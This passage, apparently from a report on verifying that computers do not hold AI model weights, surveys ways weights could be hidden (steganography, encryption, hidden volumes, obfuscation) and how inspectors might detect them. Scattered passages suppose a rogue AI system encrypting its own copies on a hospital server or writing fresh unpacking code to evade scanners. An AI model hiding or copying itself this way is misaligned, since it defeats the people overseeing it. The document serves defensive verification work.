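Reading the weights is straightforward if the file has an intact header. Without one, the verifier must work out where each array begins, how many bits each weight takes and how the rows are arranged. Differences between formats can cause trouble even when the files are intact. *Gradient-Based Model Fingerprinting for LLM Similarity Detection and Family Classification* (2025) leaves compatibility between PyTorch, ONNX, GGUF and rounded models for future work. A method that runs the model, such as Tang and colleagues', also needs a complete model and hardware powerful enough to run it.

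The reference copy may be fairly easy to arrange, because a similarity test needs only the model from which the altered versions descend. Wang and colleagues report that Hugging Face had only about 1,600 base language models in early 2025, which took up about 26 TB. A verifier could store all of them on a few large disks, although the number has certainly grown since.

Such a library does not help an arms inspector looking for a model that somebody developed in secret. The inspector could still discover that a file contains *some* model, which in many cases would be enough to start asking questions.

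### Hiding a model inside other data

Steganography hides data inside other data, called the *cover*, so that nobody suspects it is there. For example, someone could store a message in the least significant digits of a photograph's brightness values. People cannot see the change, but a statistical test may detect it.

Cachin proposed a definition of undetectability in 1998. Suppose that ordinary covers follow a probability distribution P_c and that covers with hidden data follow a distribution P_s. If the two distributions are identical, the method is perfectly secure, because no test that looks only at the data can do better than guessing. If they differ, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence* measures by how much:

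D(P_c ‖ P_s) = sum over all possible covers x of P_c(x) × log₂(P_c(x) ÷ P_s(x))

For example, suppose that the last binary digit of a pixel is 0 in 60% of ordinary pixels, but in 50% of pixels that contain hidden data. Then

D = 0.6 × log₂(0.6 ÷ 0.5) + 0.4 × log₂(0.4 ÷ 0.5) ≈ 0.029 bits per pixel

One pixel provides almost no evidence, but if the pixels are independent, a thousand of them provide about 29 bits, enough to tell the two cases apart with near certainty.

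Perfect security requires the hider to know the exact distribution of the covers. *Information Forensics and Security* (2023) explains that nobody has such knowledge of real photographs or recordings, so practical methods always leave some statistical trace. The question is how much a hider can store before the trace becomes noticeable.

Ker and colleagues answered this with the *square-root law*. For a given risk of detection, the amount of data somebody can hide grows only with the square root of the size of the cover. *Information-Theoretic Limits for Steganography in Multimedia* (2021) gives the example of a cover with four times as many elements, which can hold only twice as much hidden data. This is because natural variation in a count over n elements grows roughly with √n, while the shift caused by hidden data grows in proportion to the number of changes. If the hider makes more than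 about √n changes, the shift begins to stand out.

The law assumes that the hider's knowledge of the covers is imperfect and that the verifier knows enough about ordinary covers to notice the difference. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) describes the assumptions behind the proofs as fairly restrictive. In some models of the problem, the hidden amount grows slightly faster than the law allows, as √n × log n, and in others it grows in proportion to n. *Perfectly Secure Steganography* derives how much a hider can store without changing the distribution of the covers at all. According to *A study on the invariance in security whatever the dimension of images* (2023), an image with large uniform areas is much less secure for hiding data than one with a lot of texture.

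For a model, the sheer amount of data is a serious obstacle even without the law. At an illustrative rate of 1%,

cover needed = 13.5 GB ÷ 0.01 = 1.35 TB

That is 270,000 photographs of 5 MB each, more than fits on a one-terabyte disk. If the verifier can combine evidence from the whole collection, the square-root law means the hider needs far more. Suppose that 1% is the most a single photograph can hold at an acceptable risk. The model is 270,000 times larger than what fits in one photograph, so it would need 270,000² photographs, or about 365 million GB. A hider who faces a weaker test, or accepts a greater risk, could manage with much less. But a verifier should investigate if a modest computer holds even 1.35 TB of photographs that no one opens.

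Random data are the important exception. In a disk area the owner has filled with random bytes, the distribution is known exactly, since every byte value is equally likely. Encrypted weights look the same, so they could replace the entire area without leaving a statistical trace in it. Hiding 13.5 GB of weights then requires only 13.5 GB of random-looking data.

### The price of each alteration

The alterations that defeat an exact hash are easy to make and often have no drawbacks. Those that defeat a good similarity test tend to have more, as the table shows. This comparison is for a verifier who has the original model and can read whatever weights the scan finds.

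| Alteration | Hash of the whole file | Similarity tests | Cost to the hider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering neurons | Fails | Bit comparison and position test fail; alignment and product tests work | None in space or quality |
| Rounding | Fails | Product test works at 8 and 6 bits | Some loss of quality, but a smaller file |
| Fine-tuning | Fails | Usually work; the signal weakens after long retraining | Computing time |
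| Changing the number of layers | Fails | Product test does not apply; alignment test can work | Usually more training to restore quality |
| Distillation from random weights | Fails | Tests of inherited weights fail | A new training run |
| Splitting across machines | Fails | Alignment test may recognise single layers | Every machine must be available to run the model |
| Steganography at a rate of 1% | Fails | Fail until somebody extracts the weights | 100 times the space |

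A hider could also train a model specifically to escape a test, as Thakur and Khoury tried with a small network. Bringing its score down to the detection threshold reduced performance by 1.5%, and getting reliably below the threshold reduced it by 12%. Many hiders would accept a 1.5% loss, though Thakur and Khoury caution that other attacks and larger models might give different results. *SELF* (2025), which uses another weight-based test, reports a more encouraging result for verifiers, as Llama 2 remained recognisable even after fine-tuning had badly damaged its performance.

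A verifier can make this kind of training harder by keeping part of the test secret. Tang and colleagues assume that the hider knows their method but not the 200 texts. Secrecy protects the test only if the verifier can run it without showing the prover the texts, which is difficult if the model has to run on the prover's own computer.

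## Encryption: what a scanner sees and what an inspector can demand

The tests for related weights only work if the verifier can read the weights. An encryption program turns a file into *ciphertext*, which looks like random bytes, and only someone with the *key* can turn it back. The key is a secret number, usually 128 or 256 bits long. An ordinary laptop can encrypt a 13.5 GB model in under a minute, and decrypting it restores every weight exactly.

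### What secure encryption guarantees

Cryptographers define security with a game. CS 161's *Symmetric-Key Encryption*, a textbook chapter from the University of California, Berkeley, describes the usual version. An attacker called Eve chooses two messages of the same length and gives them to Alice. Alice picks one at random, encrypts it and sends back the ciphertext. The encryption is not secure if Eve can guess which message Alice encrypted with a probability above 1/2.

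Even if Eve chose the weights of a well-known model as one message and a file of zeros as the other, she could not tell which one Alice had encrypted. Having the original model therefore does not help her recognize an encrypted copy, although it helps a lot with altered copies.

Designers of modern ciphers aim for a stronger property, which is that nobody can tell ciphertext from random bytes. For any test that gives a yes or no answer,

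advantage = | P(yes, given ciphertext) − P(yes, given random bytes) |

The cipher is secure if every test that finishes in a feasible time has an advantage very close to zero. The time limit matters because a test with unlimited time could try every key. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, possible 128-bit keys. A billion computers that each tried a billion keys a second would need about ten trillion years to try them all. Nobody has proved that the ciphers in common use are secure in this sense. People trust them because cryptographers have tried for decades to break them and failed.

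Practical ciphers let an observer see how long a message is, according to CS 161. A scanner that finds a block of ciphertext can therefore tell the most data it could hold, but nothing else about its contents. A 1 GB block is too small for a 13.5 GB model, even if the owner compressed the model first. A 500 GB block could hold 37 copies of the model or only padding. The owner may have split a model between blocks, so the verifier should add up the sizes of all the unreadable blocks before ruling out a model.

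### Weights, compressed files and ciphertext

Unencrypted weights look quite different from ciphertext. The entropy formula applies to any set of values, not just bytes. *70% Size, 100% Accuracy* (Zhang, Sui and colleagues, 2025) applies it separately to the sign, exponent and mantissa (the finer digits) of bfloat16 numbers.

| Part of each weight | Bits stored | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | 1 | Close to 1 |
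| Exponent | 8 | About 2.6 |
| Mantissa | 7 | Close to 7 |

The weights hold about 10.6 bits of information per 16 bits of storage, or 5.3 bits per byte. Almost all the waste is in the exponent. Only about 40 of its 256 possible values occur in the weights, and a few of those values account for most of the weights.

Zhang and colleagues used this waste to compress models. Their format, DFloat11, gives common exponents short codes and rare ones long codes, and leaves the sign and mantissa unchanged. It shrank the largest version of Llama 3.1 from about 812 GB to 551 GB, and decompression restored every bit. *ZipCCL* (2026) uses a simpler code to speed up data exchange between processors during training. It uses three bits for each exponent, enough to label the seven most common values and mark the rest as exceptions, which reduces a 16-bit number to about 11 bits.

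These compression methods remove the redundant patterns that let a scanner recognise weights without a header. After compression, every part of the file is close to its maximum entropy, so a scanner that measures only entropy may not be able to tell a compressed model from ciphertext. A verifier who knows the compression format can still decompress the file without a key.

Lossless compression can shrink a 54 GB model to about 38 GB, so a verifier should not clear a 40 GB block of ciphertext just because the uncompressed model would not fit in it.

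| Data | Entropy in bits per byte | What the verifier can do without a key |
|---|---|---|
| English text | 4 to 5 | Read it |
| Plain 16-bit weights | About 5.3, measured by part | Recognise and compare them |
| Losslessly compressed weights | Close to 8 | Decompress them, if the format is known |
| Ciphertext | Close to 8 | Measure its size |

### Telling ciphertext from compressed data

Most of the high-entropy data on a normal computer is harmless. Office documents, photographs and films are all compressed, so high entropy is a poor test for encryption, as *EnCoD* (De Gaspari, Hitaj and colleagues, 2020) points out. The verifier can check an intact film by playing it. Fragments of deleted files are harder to identify because they often lack the header that shows the file type.

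A common statistical test for fragments is chi-squared, which compares how often each byte value occurs with how often it would occur in random data:

χ² = sum over the 256 byte values of (observed count − expected count)² ÷ expected count

In a 2,048-byte fragment of random data, each byte value should occur eight times on average, and χ² should be about 255, typically varying by about 23 either way. A compressed format with a long-run entropy of 7.99 bits per byte would have an expected χ² of only about 283 for a fragment this size, so many compressed fragments would pass as random. With a million bytes, the expected value would rise to about 14,000, and the difference would be obvious. Long runs are therefore much easier to classify than fragments, as long as the verifier can tell where each run starts and ends.

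*Reliable Detection of Compressed and Encrypted Data* (2021) compared several methods on fragments of data. Chi-squared had low accuracy at every fragment size. HEDGE, which combines several statistical tests, improved with larger fragments but remained about 10 percentage points less accurate than EnCoD, a classifier that De Gaspari and colleagues trained on examples. A one-terabyte disk holds about 490 million fragments of 2,048 bytes. If they were all compressed or encrypted, that difference in accuracy would mean almost 50 million more wrong labels.

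A verifier who mistakes ciphertext for part of a film may clear the area that holds the model, whereas the opposite mistake only wastes some time. Even with a perfect classifier, the verifier would learn only which areas are encrypted.

### Why encryption is weak evidence

Many Windows laptops and practically all recent phones now encrypt their storage by default, so encryption is no longer unusual enough to attract suspicion. *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), a draft for the US standards agency NIST, describes self-encrypting drives, which encrypt everything in their main storage area and give the owner no way to turn this off.

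Suppose that 1% of the computers in a group hold a model, and that all of those have encrypted disks, as do 95% of the others. Finding an encrypted disk then raises the chance that a computer holds a model from 1% to about 1.05%, which is too small a change to justify an accusation.

Whole-disk encryption does not block a scanner running on the machine while the disk is unlocked, because the operating system decrypts each file as the scanner reads it. A verifier who switches the machine off and copies the raw disk may get only ciphertext. Copying the disk before scanning is good practice on an unencrypted machine, but on an encrypted one the verifier needs the key or a machine that is still unlocked. A weakness of scanning the running machine is that it relies on the prover's operating system to show every file.

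### Hidden volumes

A prover who hands over one key may be withholding another. *Deniable encryption* lets someone give a false but convincing account of what a ciphertext contains. *Plausible Deniability in Fully Homomorphic Computation* (2026) credits the idea to Canetti and colleagues, whose method lets a sender make a ciphertext appear to contain a different message.

The simplest example of this principle is a cipher whose key is as long as the message. Each bit of ciphertext is 1 if the message bit and the key bit differ, and 0 if they match. The ciphertext 0110 decrypts to 1010 with the key 1100, and to 0011 with the key 0101. An inspector who has only the ciphertext cannot tell which key the sender used. A 13.5 GB model would need a 13.5 GB key, so the scheme is impractical for most purposes.

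*Hidden volumes* achieve a similar effect with short keys. As *The Block-based Mobile PDE Systems Are Not Secure* (2022) describes them, the software first fills the whole disk with random data. It then creates a public volume with one key and a hidden volume with another, starting at a secret position towards the end of the disk. An owner under pressure gives up the key to the public volume, which contains believable files. The rest of the disk looks like the original random data, whether or not there is a hidden volume.

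TrueCrypt, a free program its developers later abandoned, made hidden volumes widely available, and VeraCrypt still offers them. Other systems scatter the hidden data across the disk's free space and keep several copies, because ordinary files may overwrite some of them.

The size limit still applies. If a 500 GB public volume contains 50 GB of files, up to 450 GB could belong to a hidden volume, more than enough for a large model.

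### What the operating system gives away

Hidden volumes are harder to use safely than the mathematics of their encryption suggests. In *Defeating Encrypted and Deniable File Systems* (2008), Czeskis, St. Hilaire and colleagues tested TrueCrypt 5.1a on Windows Vista. They assumed that an inspector could copy the disk only once, the hardest case for the inspector. They examined what other programs had written outside the hidden volume while that volume was open, and did not try to break the encryption.

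The simplest evidence came from Windows, which automatically created a shortcut to each file the user opened. The shortcut recorded the file's name, its dates and the serial number of the volume that held it. An inspector could ask the owner to open every volume on the computer, then compare the volumes' serial numbers with those in the shortcuts. A shortcut whose number matched none of the opened volumes would show that there was, or had been, another volume.

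Microsoft Word saved recovery copies of open documents on the ordinary disk, then deleted them without overwriting the data. The researchers edited seven documents on a hidden volume, closed the volume, and recovered most of the documents in full with a free tool. After a restart, they could still recover half. Google Desktop, a search program, kept old versions of documents from the hidden volume if the user had turned on its enhanced search, and anyone could find them by searching for a word they contained.

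A program that runs models could leave similar evidence. If LM Studio's log contains the path of a model file on drive F, for example, and the owner cannot produce a drive F, the verifier has good reason to ask for another key. These leaks occur when somebody opens the hidden volume, so there may be nothing to find if nobody has opened it since the operating system was last installed.

Newer software has closed some of the leaks. TrueCrypt 6.0, which came out shortly before the study appeared, could hide an entire operating system, so that programs would write their traces inside the hidden area. Schneier, one of the researchers, acknowledged in *TrueCrypt's Deniable File System* (2008) that they had not broken this version but said he would not trust it. Researchers later found faults in VeraCrypt's hidden operating system that can reveal it from a single copy of the drive, so his caution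 seems to have been justified.

Czeskis and colleagues also point out that software supporting hidden volumes can harm an honest owner. If the police keep demanding a second password, an owner with no hidden volume cannot prove that none exists. An honest prover who uses such software has the same problem with a verifier, even after handing over every key.

### Copying the disk more than once

Comparing two copies of a disk made at different times can reveal a hidden volume that somebody used in between. *Towards Designing A Secure Plausibly Deniable System for Mobile Devices* (2020) explains that writing to a hidden volume changes bytes in the public volume's supposedly free space, where nothing should change. *DataLair* (2017) concludes that a safe design must make every change on the disk look like the result of ordinary public use, which TrueCrypt is not designed to do.

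In *A Multiple Snapshot Attack on Deniable Storage Systems*, Fredrickson, Barker and Long (2021) built what they describe as the first working detector of this kind. They tested it on Artifice, which scatters hidden data over a disk's free space and runs from a separate USB drive to avoid the leaks found in TrueCrypt. The detector compares two copies of the disk, taken at different times, and records a 1 for each block that changed and a 0 for each that didn't. In the record 1 0 1 1 1 0 1, two changed blocks are isolated and three form a chain. Artifice's scattered writes produce many isolated blocks, whereas ordinary file systems mostly write in chains.

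The researchers copied one Linux desktop's disk 53 times over several months and used the differences to simulate thousands of other disks. Each simulated disk had 100 GB of free space and 25 GB of ordinary changes between two copies. Artifice stored every hidden block six times. Five percent of the test disks had hidden volumes, and the detector used only the share of changes that were single blocks.

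| Size of hidden volume | Hidden volumes missed | Clean disks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 GB | 32% | 0.4% |
| 0.5 GB | 6.3% | 0.4% |
| 0.75 GB | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| 1 GB | 0% | 0.4% |
| 1.25 GB | 0% | 0.4% |

A 13.5 GB model is far larger than any of these volumes. Six copies would take up 81 of the 100 GB of free space, and a verifier would notice a change that large without statistics.

The false-alarm rate might be quite different for other people's computers, because all the simulated disks derive from a single real one. Even at 0.4%, if one disk in a thousand had a hidden volume, only about a fifth of the alarms would be correct. TrueCrypt's hidden volumes are also not scattered, so their changes would probably form ordinary-looking chains. To catch them, the verifier would have to look at *where* the disk had changed, which requires the key to the public volume.

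Comparing two copies of a computer's storage can show that nobody added a model between inspections, but it cannot reveal a dormant model that was already there. If the owner stored the model before the first copy and left it alone, the two copies will be identical in that area.

### Demanding the key

The simplest response to an unreadable area is to ask the owner to open it. In Britain, the Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act 2000 lets the police and some other authorities, with the proper permission, order a person to decrypt data or hand over the key. A person who refuses can be imprisoned for up to two years, or up to five in cases that involve national security or child indecency.

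Under the act, the authority needs reasonable grounds to believe that the person has a key. If the person produces enough evidence to raise a real doubt about this, the prosecution must prove beyond reasonable doubt that they had the key. An inspector can often meet this standard for an ordinary encrypted disk that its owner uses every day, but a well-made hidden volume gives the inspector no grounds to believe that a second key exists. A company might also decide that a valuable model is worth the risk of a conviction.

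In other cases, there may be nobody an inspector can order to decrypt the data. A national law is of little use against another government, so two states would have to write a duty to open encrypted storage into their agreement. If an AI system encrypted its own copy on a hospital's server, the hospital's staff would never have had the key.

Even a cooperative owner may have reason to object to handing over the key to a whole disk, because it would let inspectors read any medical records and trade secrets stored there as well as any model. Governments will be especially reluctant to let foreign inspectors read everything on a computer.

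### Taking the key from memory

ZEN, the tool from Georgia Tech, recovers a running model's decrypted weights from memory. An inspector can also search memory for the key, which decrypts the rest of the encrypted area.

Forensic tools can often find encryption keys in memory. AES, the most widely used cipher, expands a 16-byte key into 176 bytes before encrypting anything, and programs usually keep the expanded version in memory. A tool can treat every run of 16 bytes as a possible key, expand it and check whether the following 160 bytes match. Random data has a negligible chance of matching.

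This method can also find a dormant model on an unlocked disk, because software that encrypts a whole disk normally keeps the key in memory until the computer shuts down. People responding to a rogue AI may want to cut the power immediately, but that could destroy the only copy of the key they can reach and leave them with a disk that nobody can check.

The method fails if the volume was closed when the inspector arrived, or if the processor encrypts its memory. It also fails on self-encrypting drives, which keep the key inside the drive.

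### Failing whatever nobody can open

A verifier who can't obtain a key can refuse to certify the computer. Under a strict rule, the prover must open every high-entropy area or fail the inspection. The verifier then doesn't need to detect hidden volumes, because random-looking free space counts against the prover whether or not it contains anything.

An honest prover may be unable to meet a demand to decrypt everything. People forget passwords, and companies store encrypted backups for customers whose keys they do not have. Anyone who has used TrueCrypt as intended will have large areas of random data that no key can decrypt. A fair rule would let the prover either decrypt an area or overwrite it, although it would be unreasonable to demand that a company overwrite a customer's only backup.

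The verifier could also tolerate small amounts of unreadable data. An allowance of 1 GB per computer would be too small to hide a whole 13.5 GB model on one machine. But across 10,000 computers the allowances would total 10,000 GB, enough for about 740 copies split into pieces. The parties would therefore need to set a limit for the whole network and decide which computers belong to it.

### When the key no longer exists

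Suppose a company encrypted a model and then destroyed the key. The ciphertext is still on the disk, but nobody can run the model or recover any of its weights. Whether the model is still present depends on what the parties meant by presence and on whether the key is really gone.

NIST's *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (SP 800-88 Revision 2, 2025), the standard guidance on erasing data, accepts this method under the name *cryptographic erase*. It defines sanitization as making access to data infeasible "for a given level of effort", so the bytes themselves can stay. The revision expanded the guidance on cryptographic erase, but now refers readers to outside standards for most other erasure techniques.

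In their July draft, Chandramouli and Hibbard explain that erasing a disk by destroying its encryption key is appealing because it usually takes a fraction of a second, while overwriting a large disk takes hours. They advise against this method if anyone stored sensitive data on the device before turning on encryption, because unencrypted remains may survive. They also require the destruction of every copy of the key, and warn against relying on the method where keys have been backed up, unless the organisation is highly confident about how and where it stored them. According to BitRaser's *NIST 800 88 R2 Media Sanitization Guidelines*, a summary by a seller of erasure software, the final version keeps the concern about backups and calls for encryption of at least 128-bit strength.

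These conditions make sense for the guide's usual reader, an organisation that wants to sell or discard a disk without exposing its own data. The organisation knows where it kept the keys and has good reason to destroy them. But a verifier deals with an owner who may want to recover the data later. The owner could destroy the computer's copy of the key while the inspector watches and keep another copy at home.

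A 256-bit key is 32 bytes, or 64 characters in hexadecimal. It fits on a slip of paper, and a determined person could memorise it. A verifier who accepts cryptographic erasure therefore has to look for a 32-byte key that could be anywhere, instead of searching one computer for 13.5 GB of data.

A court might reasonably accept key destruction as deletion if the company used self-encrypting drives and kept good records, especially if the court could punish the company for lying. In an arms control inspection, or after an AI system has encrypted its own copies, the verifier should treat the ciphertext as a possible model until someone overwrites it.

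## What has been proved about the limits of scanning

Some questions about programs have no reliable automatic answer, even when the files are unencrypted and a scanner can read every byte. Most of the proofs concern computer viruses, so working out what they mean for a search for AI models takes some care.

### Cohen's contradictory virus

The best-known proof is by Fred Cohen, who ran some of the first experiments with computer viruses. He set out the argument in *Cure of Computer Viruses* (1984) and published it in a journal as *Computer Viruses* (1987). By his definition, a virus infects other programs, which means that it inserts a copy of itself into them. The copy doesn't have to be identical to the original.

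Suppose a detector, D, can read any program and correctly determine whether it is a virus. Cohen describes a program that runs D on itself and then does the opposite of what D predicts. If D outputs "virus", the program exits without infecting anything, so it is not a virus. If D outputs "not a virus", the program infects other files, so it is one. D is wrong either way, and since the argument works for any D, no perfect detector exists.

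The short proof has a small gap. According to *Undecidable Problems in Malware Analysis*, a survey by Selçuk, Orhan and Batur, Steinparz pointed out in 1991 that D might itself be a virus. Any program that ran D would then spread an infection, so the answer "virus" could be correct. Cohen also gave a more formal proof that a perfect virus detector would solve the *halting problem*, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever finish. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can solve this problem in every case.

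The same argument rules out a perfect detector of capable models. A program that holds a model's weights could run the detector on itself, stay silent if the result is "capable", and answer the user's questions if the result is "not capable". Either way, the detector would be wrong about the program's behaviour. But the silent program still has the weights on the disk, so a verifier looking for stored weights would want it flagged anyway.

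### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice proved a much more general result in 1951 about *semantic* properties of programs, which depend only on the output a program gives for each input. Rice's theorem states that no program can correctly decide whether any given program has a particular semantic property, unless every program has that property or none does. A property that no program can decide correctly for all programs is called *undecidable*.

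"This program contains a capable model" is a semantic property if "capable" means that the program gives good answers to difficult questions. Some programs do and some don't, so the theorem applies. To see why, suppose a program R could always recognise a capable model. Take any other program, A, and build a new program T that

1. runs A and ignores its output, then
2. runs a well-known capable model on the user's question.

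T gives the same answers as the model if A finishes, and no answers if A runs forever. R could therefore examine T to determine whether A finishes, which would solve the halting problem.

Rice's theorem does not cover *structural* properties, which depend on how a program is written or stored. For example, anyone can check whether a program's description has at most 100 states by counting them. This example comes from *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026), a preprint that applies the theorem to AI safety. Whether a disk holds a particular sequence of bytes is also a structural property. A program that carries a model's weights but never uses them can behave exactly like one without them, so the two have the same semantic properties, but a hash check can distinguish them.

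The difficulty arises again if the verifier wants to find the weights in *any* form. Selçuk and colleagues describe a proof by Royal and others that no method can always tell, from a program and its data, whether the program will unpack a second program hidden in the data and run it.

It is also reasonable to doubt that Rice's theorem applies to capability at all. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that intelligence probably depends on speed as well as on answers. Two programs can give identical answers while one takes a second and the other a thousand years, so a property that depends on speed is not semantic. Fox concludes that Rice's theorem alone cannot settle whether intelligence is decidable, and that the question remains open.

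A time limit can make it practical to test whether a program is a capable model. For example, if the parties define a capable model as one that correctly answers 80% of a fixed list of 1,000 questions, within a minute each, the verifier can test a program by running it for at most 17 hours. But this test could miss a program that answers well only after the user types a password, and the verifier could not try every password if there were 2¹²⁸ possibilities.

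### One virus that every detector gets wrong

Cohen proved that every virus detector fails on some program, but his proof leaves open whether each virus could have its own perfect detector. *An Undetectable Computer Virus* (Chess and White, 2000) showed that some viruses have no perfect detector.

"An Undetectable Computer Virus" (Chess and White, 2000) describes a virus containing a subroutine that it replaces with a random program whenever it spreads. Each copy first runs its subroutine on itself, and exits if the subroutine returns "true". For any detector, one possible copy of the virus has that detector as its subroutine. If the detector flags this copy, the copy exits without spreading and the alarm is false. If the detector passes it, the copy spreads and the detector has missed a virus. The detector fails in this way even if whoever wrote it had a sample of the virus and understood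 it completely.

Chess and White do not think this matters much in practice, because nobody would complain about a false alarm on a program that differs from a working virus only in this contrived way. Antivirus programs also raise false alarms on an enormous number of possible files that will never exist on anyone's computer. They say the theorems do justify dismissing, without further study, any claim to detect "all possible viruses known and unknown". A verifier can treat a similar claim about AI models the same way.

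A file of weights does not rewrite itself, so a court looking for one known model does not face a problem like this virus. An AI system that wrote new unpacking code for each copy of itself would be more like the virus. Even then, a scanner could flag every program that seemed to belong to the family, though it would raise some false alarms.

### When the virus has a limited length

Real scanners have an easier problem because they look for known viruses of limited length. Spinellis (2003) showed in *Reliable Identification of Bounded-Length Viruses Is NP-Complete* that even this problem can be very hard.

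His proof uses logical formulas such as

(x₀ or x₁) and not x₀

and asks whether any choice of true and false for the variables makes the whole formula true. Here x₀ = false and x₁ = true works. With 100 variables there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, combinations. The problem is *NP-complete*, which means that a correct solution is quick to check but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly. If somebody found such a method, it would also solve thousands of other problems that have resisted decades of effort.

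Spinellis describes a virus that carries a logical formula, tries one combination of values for its variables per generation, and marks itself "true" once one has worked. To tell whether a program marked "true" is a descendant of the original virus, a detector has to determine whether the formula has a solution. A fast and perfectly reliable detector for such viruses would therefore also be a fast way to determine whether such formulas have solutions.

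He then shows that a practical scanner can easily avoid the problem by flagging every program with this structure, whatever the formula or the contents of the record. The scanner will sometimes flag a "descendant" that could never have arisen, but it needs only one pass through the file. A verifier can often do the same with models by flagging anything that looks like a large array of weights, without first working out what the array can do.

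### Detectors that may be wrong or unsure

All these proofs assume a detector that must answer "yes" or "no" about every possible program and never make a mistake. Relaxing any of these requirements makes detectors possible (Evans, 2017, *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*).

One option is to let the detector answer "don't know". Selçuk and colleagues describe a tool by Christodorescu and others that compares a program's behaviour with templates such as "decrypts part of itself in a loop" and answers either "yes" or "don't know". Although the general version of this task is undecidable, the tool recognised all 14 variants of two families of email worms, Netsky and Bagle. It missed all seven variants of a third, Sober, because the prototype could not handle calls to one of Microsoft's software libraries, a limitation unrelated to undecidability. It passed 97.78% of a collection of harmless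 programs and could not analyse the rest.

A similar tool, MineSweeper, looks for hidden behaviour that starts only on a certain date or command. Finding such behaviour is also undecidable in general, but MineSweeper found the trigger in every real malware sample its developers tried, taking 2 to 28 minutes. These results are encouraging, but the malware was not written to defeat these tools. Cohen had already noted that a virus can be written to evade any given detection scheme, even though every virus can be detected by some scheme.

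Another option is to put the burden of proof on the prover. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) argues for this approach to a different property, whether an AI system does what its designers intend. No algorithm can decide this for every system, but developers can build systems from a limited set of operations that they have already proved safe. An inspector could likewise permit only approved software. The inspector would then not need to work out what an unknown program does, but would refuse many harmless programs.

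### Real computers are finite

Turing's and Rice's theorems assume a computer with unlimited memory. A real computer has a fixed number of bits, so it can be in only a fixed number of states. If it returns to an earlier state without new input, it will repeat its steps forever. In principle, one can therefore solve the halting problem for such a machine by running the program until it finishes or repeats a state.

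For a computer with 16 GB of memory,

number of states = 2^(128 billion)

which is a number with about 39 billion digits. Nobody could wait that long, so for a finite machine "impossible" turns into "possible but far too expensive" in the worst case. Gumbau Mezquita makes the same distinction in more formal terms. For one fixed finite system, safety is decidable but can be intractable. It becomes undecidable again if the guarantee has to cover every finite system at once, as he thinks it must for an AI that keeps rewriting itself. An inspector with one particular computer to check does not need such a guarantee.

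The worst case may also be rare. Ordinary weights raise no halting problem, because the number of multiplications and additions needed to produce each token is known in advance. A verifier who has readable weights, the right program and enough hardware can run the model.

### Can a program be made unreadable and still run?

Cryptographers have also studied *program obfuscation*, which scrambles a program but, unlike encryption, leaves it able to run. This goes much further than reordering neurons. The ideal is a *virtual black box*, a program whose code reveals only what one could learn by running it on chosen inputs.

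*On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010; the full version of a 2001 paper) proves that no method can rewrite every program so that someone reading the code learns no more than they could by running it. The core of the proof uses two small programs. Program C outputs a secret number b when given another secret number a, and outputs 0 otherwise. Program D takes a program as its input and outputs 1 if that program outputs b when given a.

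Anyone who has the code of both programs can run D on C and get 1, however thoroughly the code is scrambled. If C were replaced by a program that always outputs 0, D would output 0. To tell these cases apart, a person who can only send inputs to the programs and read the outputs would have to guess a, which is infeasible if a is 128 bits long. So the code always reveals something that this person can't learn. Barak and colleagues extend the result to single programs and to obfuscators with unlimited computing time. Under common cryptographic assumptions, it also holds for a simple kind of neural network, circuits with a fixed number of layers of threshold gates.

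This proof gives a verifier little reassurance, because it relies on what Barak and colleagues call a somewhat contrived example and doesn't show that any particular language model is impossible to obfuscate. They also proposed weaker goals for obfuscation that the proof does not rule out.

*Indistinguishability obfuscation* requires that if two programs have the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can feasibly tell their obfuscated versions apart. "Feasibly" has the same meaning here as in the definition of a secure cipher. For years, every proposed construction needed assumptions invented for the purpose, and researchers broke several of them. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) gave a construction that relies on four problems with a longer history. Two involve solving linear equations that contain errors, one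 concerns mathematical groups already used in cryptography, and one concerns simple generators of random-looking bits.

In theory, this would be enough to hide a working model. A calculator program could also contain a model that runs only if the user types a password. The program would store the random-looking output of a generator applied to the password, instead of the password itself. If someone replaced this stored value with a truly random one, almost certainly no password would match it, and the model could never run. The program would then behave exactly like an ordinary calculator padded to the same size, so the obfuscated versions of the two programs would look alike. Nobody without the password could notice that the stored value had changed. A verifier without the password therefore could not tell the obfuscated program with the working model from an obfuscated calculator.

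The verifier could still see the program's size. The program has to contain the whole model, and a calculator that takes up many gigabytes would be suspicious.

Computing time is another obstacle for the hider. Under the theorem, obfuscation takes *polynomial time*, which means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the program's size, but how long it takes depends heavily on that power. A model with 27 billion parameters needs roughly 27 billion multiplications per token. On a machine that performs 10¹⁵ steps a second, a method whose time grew with the square of this number would take about eight days, and one whose time grew with the cube would take about 600 million years. These figures are illustrations that leave out constant factors, which could be very large. Someone who wants to hide a dormant model doesn't need such a method, because ordinary encryption is enough.

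### Which failures the theorems explain

Undecidability causes few of the failures a verifier is likely to encounter. One way to see this is to ask whether unlimited computing time would help.

| Failure | Cause | Would unlimited computing time help? |
|---|---|---|
| A hash list misses a fine-tuned model | The test is too narrow | Not needed, as a similarity test can often find it |
| An encrypted model looks like random data | The cipher is secure and the verifier lacks the key | Yes, the verifier could try every key of ordinary length |
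| The model is on a drive that somebody unplugged | The verifier lacks access | No |
| An unknown program unpacks and runs a model only under some hidden condition | Undecidable in general, and possibly intractable on a real computer | Yes, on a finite computer whose possible inputs are also limited |

Only the problem in the last row follows from the theorems, and a verifier can deal with it by refusing unknown programs. Encrypted models are a more common problem. The verifier needs the right to search the building to find an unplugged drive.

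## Whether the computer reports its own contents truthfully

The proofs about the limits of scanning assume a scanner that can read every byte on a disk. A real scanner receives only the bytes that the rest of the computer passes to it. The prover controls the computer, and if any part of it has been altered to leave out the model's weights, even a perfect scanner would miss them.

### The path of a read request

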